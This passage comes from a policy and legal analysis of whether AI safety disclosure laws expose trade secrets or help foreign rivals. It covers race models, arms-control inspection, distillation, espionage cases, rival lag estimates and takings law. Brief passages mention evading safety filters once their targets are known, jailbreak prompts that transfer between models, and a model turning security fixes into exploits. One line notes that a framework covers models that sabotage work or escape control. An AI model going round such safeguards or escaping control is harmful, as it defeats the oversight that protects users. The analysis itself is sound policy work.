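A central question is therefore which side of the threshold AI is on, and nobody has measured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one or when states are confident of rapid progress. In 2023 they described talk of imminent human-level AI as hype, citing a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at all tasks by 2060. Two years later, CSET's written testimony to the House subcommittee noted that the heads of leading AI companies were predicting AI as capable as human experts within two to five years. Successive frontier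 models also build heavily on their predecessors. By the criteria in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the case for openness is weaker than it was when they wrote. However, in a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that top laboratories published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the earlier model would not predict. They also warned readers against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

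They illustrate the model with Cold War history. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. An honest Soviet account of its weakness might have prevented much of this buildup. But public knowledge intensified competition that same month, when the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Washington that it was in a close race. President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite program that he had allowed to drift. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, and its rivals did not know enough to race against it.

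These cases show that both effects are possible, but four or five chosen examples cannot establish how common each one is. Sputnik was also not much like a safety report, because the satellite itself revealed what the Soviet Union could do. Companies publish their safety reports at release, when people can already see from the launch what the model can do, and they file results about internal use confidentially. The passages most likely to startle a foreign government are forecasts, such as Google's warning about the cyberattack abilities of later Gemini revisions.

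### What a rival does when it learns it is behind

Whether disclosure calms rivals depends on how laggards react to learning how far behind they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state that knows it is far behind to stop gambling, and they cite countries such as Argentina and Brazil that could have built nuclear weapons but accepted limits in return for peaceful nuclear technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis, similarly finds that the weaker state waits to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard has little capability.

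*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players tended more strongly to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Unsafe development offered a way to catch up in that game, which may explain why players who were behind did not give up. The stakes for a volunteer are tiny compared with those for a government, but the result is a reason not to assume that China would relax if it learned that American models were well ahead.

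State disclosure laws also create a situation that neither race model covers. In the models, either both sides' capabilities are public or neither side's are, but American laws make American companies publish while leaving Washington's knowledge of foreign laboratories largely unchanged. Disclosure could therefore correct an exaggerated fear of American progress in Beijing without correcting an exaggerated fear of Chinese progress in Washington, the kind of mistake that drove the missile build-up after 1957. Correcting fears on both sides would require both to disclose and each to believe the other.

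Keeping capabilities secret in order to win risks provoking a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest because it makes the state's opponents more likely to race. If foreign officials see growing secrecy as a sign that the United States is rushing, secrecy might produce the reaction it was meant to avoid. At home, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make it harder to hold a robust public debate about the risks.

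### What inspection exposes

Arms-control negotiators have faced a similar problem. States could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to let one side see enough to know that the other is not cheating, but inspectors who visit a military base to check for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A state will refuse inspections that expose it to attack.

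In one model of arms control, one state might arm and the other watches it. Deterring cheating requires a minimum level of openness, so that the watching state would catch it often enough. Above a maximum level, the watching state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

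Inspections can expose what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, meaning other sensitive information that an inspector sees along the way. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear weapons material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would have to see many military bases, because small teams could do the work at any of them. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left to hide, but other countries could not confirm this, and the uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

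A published report on an AI model's dangerous capabilities has colocated secrets too. Imagine that a company reports that its new model has crossed the company's danger threshold for cyberattacks. Readers who want to check whether the company is acting responsibly will ask for progressively more detail, and each request exposes something else:

| Passage in the report | What readers can check | What a rival or attacker may learn |
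|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed the threshold | Whether the company applied the safeguards it promised | Roughly how advanced the company is |
| Scores by type of task | Whether the conclusion follows from the results | Where the model is strongest, and a target for rivals' models |
| How testers drew out the model's best performance | Whether the tests understated the danger | Techniques for improving or misusing a model |
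| Which safeguards failed in testing | Whether the company fixed them | A way past them, if it has not |

A country that reveals information about its weapons under an arms-control agreement gets limits on its rival's weapons in return. When a company publishes information under a state law, foreign rivals who read it concede nothing, so a national-security official is right to count the exposure as a security loss with no matching gain from abroad. The disclosure benefits the American public and anyone abroad whom a safer model protects.

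Lawmakers can let people check a company's claims without informing its rivals, because the people who need to check are mostly not rivals. Arms negotiators lacked this option because an arms-control inspector usually works for the adversary. Toner told the House Judiciary Committee hearing that there is "not much overlap" between what companies most need to keep secret and what the public most needs to see. Where the two do overlap, she proposed secure channels to the government, or independent auditors who work inside the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. Having auditors read the files there and take nothing away also addresses part of Villasenor's objection, because the government would not accumulate the security details he expects spies to steal.

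## The replies of those who favour disclosure

Some supporters of disclosure accept that publication can harm a company or a country, and want lawmakers to decide what each kind of reader should receive. Others hold that the public should have the facts it needs to judge a catastrophic risk, even when those facts are worth money to the company. Supporters also draw on computer security, where most specialists think that hiding a design is a poor way to defend it.

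### Sorting information by reader

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) ask both what a developer should disclose and to whom. They wrote the report for a group that Governor Newsom had asked for advice in September 2024, and the final version appeared in June 2025, while the legislature was still working on SB 53. They often favor publication because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens tend to notice harm before officials do, but they think some material should go to a government agency or a certified auditor instead.

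Frontier AI developers can disclose different information to three audiences. The public gets the safety framework and the test conclusions. Government gets more, including facts about unreleased models. Outside experts see the raw record in confidence and tell everyone else whether it supports the published conclusions.

De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that US export-control rules have for decades published the thresholds that bring a product under control, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the same for AI. She criticises a June 2026 executive order under which a group led by the National Security Agency is to examine new models before release. The White House has said it will keep the group's framework secret. She accepts that the review is reasonable, but thinks it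 needs published thresholds, deadlines and outcomes. On the sorting view, confidential filing therefore supplements public disclosure.

Some free-market writers hold a version of this view. John Bailey of AEI considers mandated transparency a sensible first step and credits it with holding developers to safety commitments. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants private organizations to do much of the verification of safety claims in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He rejects a licensing agency because no single body could understand every risk of a general-purpose technology, and because both the AI industry and its opponents would pressure the agency. But he also thinks the hands-off approach that worked for software and the internet is unlikely to work for AI.

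Supporters of sorting therefore disagree about who should do the checking. Ziosi and her co-writers at Carnegie, building on the California group's work, would have government bodies verify companies' claims. Ball would give most of that job to the private sector. The law has barely begun to settle this question. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Only Illinois therefore guarantees expert review, starting in 2028.

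Anyone can test a released model without access to company files. Bommasani and colleagues value independent testers because they are numerous, diverse and have no commercial ties to the developer. The company's terms of service are often an obstacle, since researchers who look for dangerous behavior can be banned or sued under them. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. Because the testers produce the evidence themselves, the developer does not have to reveal trade secrets, but this testing covers only models that outsiders can use.

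### Could companies disclose more at no cost?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies are "not at the Pareto frontier", meaning that they could become more open without losing anything in security, trade secrets or speed. This is a stronger claim than that the benefits of disclosure outweigh its costs.

Supporters of disclosure argue that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little or no harm. They add that companies already write much of the relevant material for internal use, so sharing it takes little extra work. They also argue that general descriptions of a risk rarely help an attacker, especially when other models have shown the same risk, and that officials can receive sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided the government's security is good.

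Supporters of disclosure cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that there is room for improvement. It scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about the measures taken against them, and 15% for the effects of models in use. These low scores don't show that disclosing more would have been harmless. A company may publish nothing about a safeguard because it never thought to or because the safeguard is valuable, and the index scores both cases the same.

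One might object that if more openness did companies no harm, they would already have tried it. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a careful company gains little from publishing claims that nobody checks, because a careless one can make the same claims. Once outsiders verify the claims, the careful company stands out and has better evidence if someone sues. This is plausible, though they offer no measurement of it for AI.

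Each further demand for disclosure is also more likely to do harm than it was in 2024. The state laws now require large developers to publish some of what the group wanted, and the major companies were already publishing much of that voluntarily. What remains private in late 2026 therefore probably contains a higher proportion of real secrets.

### Can danger and commercial value be separated?

Sorting works only if safety-relevant facts can be separated from commercially valuable ones. For every serious risk, there must be a statement that lets the public judge the danger without letting a rival copy the method. An expert the public trusts must also be able to see the rest.

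The history of the tobacco industry, which Bommasani and colleagues examine at length, shows that information the public needs can be useless to competitors. In the 1950s, cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The public needed the finding, but it would not have helped a rival make a better cigarette. Similarly, a rival could not have used energy companies' early projections of global warming to find oil.

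But the premise does not always hold, even in the same industry. Massachusetts later tried to publish the additives in each brand of cigarette, which are both safety information and part of the manufacturer's recipe. The AI equivalent is Hattingh's hypothetical efficient safety test, which a competitor could rebuild from its basic idea. More generally, he adds, nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. A high-level description of a test may not show how dangerous a model is, and outsiders may sometimes need databases or the model's weights.

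Supporters of the sorting view can reply that this is why it has an expert reader. That works when the experts are independent and competent, but the public then has to take their word. The tobacco industry is a warning here too, because its companies funded research organizations that called for further study and gave the impression of a scientific controversy.

### Publishing facts even when they are valuable

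Hattingh's own answer is an exception to the trade-secret exemption. Under his draft clause, a developer could not redact a passage as a trade secret if it was needed "to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks" or to show how the developer manages them, but could still redact it to protect public safety or national security. Lawmakers could also list items that always stay private, such as model weights, and items that companies must always publish, such as the descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests are adequate. There are precedents. California already denies trade-secret protection to some health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require operators of oil storage tanks to disclose facts bearing on public health even when those facts are secret.

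He argues that the burden would be light because the developer itself would at first decide whether a secret was indispensable to the public, whether other wording would do, and whether another ground for redaction applied. This also makes the clause weak, because few companies would conclude that they had to publish their own secrets. He concedes that the clause might change little unless the state could also contest redactions.

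The effect of his draft depends largely on how the word "necessary" is read. If an auditor's opinion of a secret test is enough to reasonably inform the public, publishing the test is never necessary, and his rule gives the same results as sorting. If readers must be able to judge the test themselves, the clause covers every important test that works in an unfamiliar way, and it would fall hardest on a developer that had just invented a better one.

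The exception also does not affect the argument that disclosure would help foreign rivals. A developer that could no longer claim a passage as a trade secret could try to withhold it on national-security grounds instead.

Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, gives the public's claim a longer history. A hundred years ago, she argues, American courts repeatedly upheld laws that forced companies to reveal valuable information about what they sold:

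- In *Savage v. Jones* (1912), a maker of medicated animal feed objected to listing its ingredients and its levels of protein, fat and fiber. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement, but noted that the law did not demand the full formula.
- In *Fougera v. City of New York* (1918), sellers of patent medicines objected to giving health officials their ingredients. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, answered that a seller who disliked the condition could stay out of the market.
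- In *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a syrup company's interest in secrecy gave way to the state's power to have the nature of a product "fairly set forth".
- In *National Fertilizer v. Bradley* (1937), manufacturers said that they had spent millions of dollars on secret formulas and that farmers would mix their own copies. Nobody claimed that the fertilizer was dangerous. The Supreme Court still let South Carolina require the detailed ingredients on every label, even for fertilizer that companies had already made.

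From these cases she concludes that legislatures may require disclosure of any fact, including a core trade secret, that tells the public about a product or service on the market. She accepts that governments might use this power unwisely and discourage investment ("Undoubtedly so"), but she thinks that in a democracy the public should make that choice. Whether modern courts would agree depends on takings law.

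Her rule fits some AI disclosures better than others. A model's ability to help build a weapon is a fact about the product, and the general makeup of its training data resembles a list of ingredients. The method testers used to draw out a dangerous answer is a fact about the laboratory, and it is less clear that a label would include it. The rule is also a condition of sale, so it offers weaker support for publishing facts about models that a company uses only internally. Those are some of the most sensitive facts the company has. On the other hand, a label mainly serves buyers, who can choose another brand. Someone who has never used an AI model could still die in a catastrophe that one helped to cause, which is a stronger reason for disclosure than any the fertilizer farmers had.

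Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, argue mainly that many claimed secrets no longer have much to do with competition. Companies have tried to keep statistics on workplace injuries and staff diversity from journalists, and one sued a whistleblower who had kept files to report a possible securities violation. Graves and Katyal say companies often treat the wish to avoid embarrassment as if it were an intellectual property right. They add that the public's interest in the information often grows stronger the further a claim strays from market competition.

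A frontier developer might have the same motive for hiding a bad test result. One way to find out is to ask what a rival's engineers would do differently if they read the result. If the rival would probably only use it in advertising, the secret is protecting the developer's reputation. Graves and Katyal collected cases from outside frontier AI to show a pattern, and did not measure how common such claims are. Supporters of sorting can fully accept the complaint about sham secrets. But Graves and Katyal also hold that even when a secret is genuine, the public's interest in some disclosure can be too strong to ignore, as with chemical data or the source code of software that governments rely on. That brings them closer to Hattingh and Kapczynski.

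### Hiding a design as a defense

Computer security specialists use "security by obscurity" to criticise systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply that tradition to arguments about AI transparency.

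Supporters of disclosure concede that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, so secrecy leaves it in place for the next person who looks and keeps away outsiders who might have reported it. Publication also teaches other designers what to avoid. However, the field does not favour publishing everything at once, so researchers usually report a flaw privately first.

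Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own in six months, and the developer could fix it in one month if told about it. A private report followed by publication gets the flaw fixed five months before attackers would find it. If the flaw cannot be fixed, the private report achieves much less, and publishing the details gives attackers six extra months.

The argument applies best to the protection of model weights, which is mostly ordinary computer security. Access controls and approval rules should still work when attackers know about them, so a company that says it cannot describe them even in general terms gives readers some reason to doubt them. The argument also applies to flaws in released models. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats others, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so a developer who keeps it secret leaves other companies' users exposed. For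 the same reason, publishing it immediately is more dangerous than publishing a bug in a single program, and the other companies need the warning before the public does.

The argument that a system can stay secure after its design is published applies less well to AI safeguards. A published cipher can remain secure because it relies on a secret key that is short and easy to replace. A filter that recognizes dangerous requests has no key, so an attacker who learns what it detects knows enough to evade it, and replacing the filter may require retraining a model.

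Outside scrutiny also requires people who are able to do it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code becomes safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Thousands of people can read a program, but far fewer have the computing power and skill to investigate a frontier model, and even fewer have the expertise for biological tests.

Kerckhoffs's principle is about whether a system can withstand attack, and has no bearing on whether a competitor will copy it. Publishing a training method can be safe and still cost its owner a fortune. The principle also does not help with knowledge that is harmful in itself, such as the questions that led a model to explain how to make a pathogen. Hall and colleagues stress that openness in security has never meant disclosing every detail. Their argument supports general descriptions for everyone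 and early warnings for those who can act on them, which is close to the sorting view. It gives much less support to publishing valuable methods for their own sake.

### Where the four views part

Those who fear for trade secrets, those who fear foreign rivals, those who would sort information by reader and those who put the public's claim first disagree mainly over five questions:

- How much do rivals learn from safety documents that they could not learn elsewhere?
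- Can a government force a company to publish a real trade secret, and must it pay if it does?
- Who decides whether a redaction protects a secret or only a reputation?
- Can readers judge a danger from a summary, without the tests and training details behind it?
- Will officials keep confidential filings safe, and will they act on what they read?

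## What rivals learn from safety documents and from other sources

The documents developers have published under the new laws so far contain very little that a rival could use, and much of it was public before any law required it. Rivals learn far more by querying finished models, hiring people who know the methods, reading research papers and sometimes stealing files. But companies have worded their documents cautiously, and stricter enforcement could make disclosure more damaging.

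### What the published documents reveal

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that sabotage work or escape control. It also describes how the company sorts models into tiers of capability, protects its weights and responds to incidents.

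Anthropic wrote in the announcement that much of the framework reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The company has published a policy on the same subjects, its Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar documents, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. Rival engineers therefore had more than two years to study Anthropic's approach before the framework appeared. The framework mainly adds a legal distinction, which would probably interest a rival's lawyers more than its engineers. It contains the practices that Anthropic puts forward to comply with the law, while the older policy stays voluntary and may go further.

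Anthropic also issued system cards before California required transparency reports. The law mainly prevents companies that already published such documents from quietly stopping.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, its disclosure under California's training-data law, AB 2013, is only about 250 words long. Its most specific statement about quantity is that the datasets contain "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content". A competitor could infer little from this, even using the rule of thumb for training computation (operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens). If the competitor knew that one OpenAI model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, that model could still have anywhere between 50 billion and 50 trillion weights, because "trillions" could mean anything from about one trillion to a thousand trillion. Even that range assumes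 that the figure describes a single model, but OpenAI gave one figure for all its systems. The other dates and categories are no more useful. The summary says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, and the company's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini had already named much the same kinds of source.

Anthropic's statement is longer but contains an even less useful number. Johnston quotes it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* as describing "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, and Johnston estimates that Anthropic's figure is too low by a factor of between ten thousand and a million, so it would mislead a rival who believed it.

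Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that Anthropic discloses its use of a general-purpose web crawler, whereas OpenAI did not specify how it collects public data. But Anthropic had already described the crawler when it released Claude 4 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic's later summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) named the crawler, ClaudeBot, and gave a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026. Website owners could already identify the crawler when it visited their pages.

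Lawsuits and leaks have revealed much more specific facts about Anthropic's data. Litigation exposed the company's use of pirated book collections, which Johnston notes are missing from its AB 2013 statement. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge AI, a contractor, left a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder, and that the spreadsheet listed the websites its workers should use or avoid when helping to improve Claude. A competitor would learn more from that list than from either company's legal statement.

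Because these statements are vague, they are weak evidence that the law itself is harmless. Johnston argues that Anthropic's statement falls short of the statutory minimum. It gives no dates of first use, and it says the collection period is in the system cards, but he could not find it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. He thinks Anthropic's statement may still be the best of its kind. If California enforced the law as he reads it, companies would have to be more specific about the sources and owners of their datasets, and rivals would learn something from that.

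### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires only an ordinary customer account and a very large number of questions. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash series, and academics use distillation in research. Customers who distill a developer's model to build a competing one breach the developer's terms of service.

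Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, summarized reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had recently released about Chinese companies distilling their models. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they depend on its judgment of which customers were distilling. American developers also stand to benefit from the belief that Chinese progress depends on copying them.

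Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but that public information does not show how much this helps them. Distillation gives a developer training data that lets it shorten or skip some stages of training, but the developer does not get the weights and still needs chips, engineers and a working training process. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies trail American ones so closely.

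A distiller might learn from a safety document how a company spots suspicious accounts, but it could also find out by opening accounts and seeing which ones the company closes. Developers could make distillation harder by restricting access, but Toner warns that this would also block legitimate customers.

### Thieves, suppliers and departing employees

The best-documented theft that Toner mentions is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, a networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. While still at Google, Ding negotiated for a senior job at one Chinese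 startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison.

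Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, alleging that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

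Ding took more than 2,000 pages of the kind of material that no state frontier law requires companies to publish. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China. The trial therefore established that Google lost control of its secrets, but not that any competitor's models improved as a result.

Toner lists two other recent losses. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of that data could help train advanced models, so developers can also lose secrets through their suppliers.

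Rivals also learn methods when researchers change employers. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret, a private insight about how to design or train a model, is often only a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads to new jobs. California makes these moves easier because its courts will not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

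The strongest example of harm from publication is Hattingh's hypothetical safety test, which a competitor could rebuild from its basic idea. If one sentence in a safety document could reveal the secret, an employee could also remember it. But a departing researcher takes it to one new employer and perhaps risks a lawsuit, while publishing it on a company website would reveal it to every competitor on the same day, including those who could never have hired anyone who knew it.

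### What companies give away

Companies also publish valuable methods voluntarily. Google researchers described an early form of distillation in a 2015 paper. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which predict how much training data a model of a given size needs to make the best use of computing power. In August 2025 the research organization Epoch AI found that recent models had about 20 times as much training data per weight as the Chinchilla ratio, according to its collection of studies *Open-weight models*. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect its size and structure, which closed developers usually keep secret.

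Epoch AI's estimates of computing power suggest how far a company with fewer chips can get by combining such sources with its own research. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is about eleven times as high, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Yet the two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch's index of general capability, well within the margin of error. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, among other companies, of distillation, so the comparison cannot show how much of Kimi K2.5's performance came from any copying and how much from Moonshot's own research. It does suggest that methods for saving computing power, which opponents of disclosure least want rivals to have, already reach Chinese laboratories or originate there.

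### How far behind rivals are

Researchers estimate the lag of open-weight models by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so this lag is also a rough guide to how far China is behind. Closed Chinese models did no better than open-weight ones in Epoch's May 2026 table, where Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

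| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
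| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The July figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British government's AI testing body, which compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

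AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests of that kind. It also says its methods probably understate the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It warns that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large gains. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

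These estimates show that rivals soon match what a leading model could do at its release, but not how long any particular secret lasts. A rival can reach the same score by a different method and never discover the leader's. The leader also starts using a method before it releases the model, so its secret may have lasted well beyond the measured lag. Conversely, a rival may learn a secret within weeks and still trail because it lacks chips. A short lag doesn't show that secrets are worthless either, since the leader may stay ahead only because it keeps finding new ones.

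Epoch's and AISI's estimates can't isolate the effect of disclosure laws. Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months to four after California's laws, including SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Companies were already publishing frameworks and system cards before SB 53 took effect, and the models, the tests and the supply of chips all changed over the same period.

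### What a few months of secrecy are worth

Because the loss from publishing a secret depends on how many months publication saves rivals, the other routes bear directly on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's secret earns it $10 million a month until rivals use it too, and rivals would be using it in month four without any help. A law makes the developer publish it in month one. If rivals can use it immediately, they gain three months and the developer loses $30 million. If rivals need time to adopt the method, the loss is smaller:

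loss = monthly value × (month rivals would have used it anyway − month of publication − months they need to adopt it)

The loss is zero if the part in parentheses is negative.

| Monthly value | Rivals use it anyway in | Published in | Time to adopt | Months gained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Month 4 | Month 1 | None | 3 | $30 million |
| $10 million | Month 4 | Month 1 | 2 months | 1 | $10 million |
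| $10 million | Month 4 | Month 1 | 4 months | 0 | $0 |
| $10 million | Month 4 | Month 3 | None | 1 | $10 million |
| $10 million | Month 12 | Month 1 | None | 11 | $110 million |
| $50 million | Month 4 | Month 1 | 2 months | 1 | $50 million |

Publishing a modest secret that rivals would not have found for a year can therefore harm a developer more than publishing a very valuable one they were about to find. Developers publish transparency reports when they release a model, usually after months of using its methods, so the publication date is often closer to the fourth row than to the first.

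Leaks further reduce the loss from disclosure. If there is a 50% chance that a former employee has already given rivals the secret by month one, the expected loss in the first row falls from $30 million to $15 million. Toner argues that spies can already try to steal commercially sensitive information from the companies' own files, so lawmakers should compare the risk of disclosure with that existing risk.

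The formula can also understate the harm. Some secrets help a company discover the next one, so losing a few months of exclusive use could harm it more than the monthly figure implies. Some rivals would never have found the secret themselves, so the number of months they gain has no natural limit. The formula can overstate the harm when a safety document gives a rival only a hint, which shortens its search without ending it.

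None of the thefts and leaks in Toner's testimony involves a rival learning a valuable method from a document that a law required a developer to publish. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 gave no example either, though they were writing before it passed. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such losses don't happen, because California's duties began in January 2026 and companies have been careful about what they publish. A competitor that copied an idea from another developer's framework would have no reason to admit it, and that developer would struggle to prove it, since the idea could have come from a former employee or a research paper. Still, a developer that had lost a secret this way would have good reason to tell lawmakers and judges.

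Published technical details can help attackers when they are specific enough. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A security fix shows an attacker exactly which code was faulty, whereas a general account of a company's risk assessments does not. A system card that described a specific way past a model's safeguards before the developer had closed it would carry a similar risk.

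## Whether the law can force a trade secret into the open

A government in the United States can force a company to publish a real trade secret, but it may have to compensate the company. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires federal and state governments to pay "just compensation" when they take private property for public use. To defeat a disclosure law on this ground, a developer must show that it owns a secret, that the law would make it publish that secret, and that the loss amounts to a taking. xAI has made this argument against AB 2013, California's training-data law, but has failed so far, mostly because it has not shown the court which secret the law would expose.

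### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental studies that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required to register a pesticide for sale. Congress then let the agency publish safety data and use one company's studies to assess a rival's product. Monsanto argued that both were takings.

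The Court agreed that Monsanto's studies were property, because Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. It also agreed that an owner loses this property when the secret becomes public, since a trade secret is mostly the right to keep others out. But whether the government had *taken* the property depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed the studies.

| When Monsanto filed | What the law said about secrecy | Was it a taking? |
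|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An express promise for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From October 1978 | Open notice that the agency could use the data for rivals and publish safety findings | No |

The Court's decision depended on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", meaning a belief about the rules that it could fairly rely on when it spent its money. Monsanto had one only while the statute promised secrecy. After 1978 it knew the terms, and the Court treated its filings as a voluntary exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The Court also found no such expectation before 1972, when the law was silent. State trade-secret law made the studies property throughout, but it did not promise that the government would never disclose them.

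Two other parts of the decision matter for AI. Monsanto argued that helping its competitors was not a public use, and the Court disagreed, because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market sooner. The Court also refused to block the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

The Supreme Court has not heard another case about an alleged taking of a trade secret since *Monsanto*, though Musser notes that it still cites the decision favorably. Patents may have weaker protection, because a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

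### Total loss or a balance of factors

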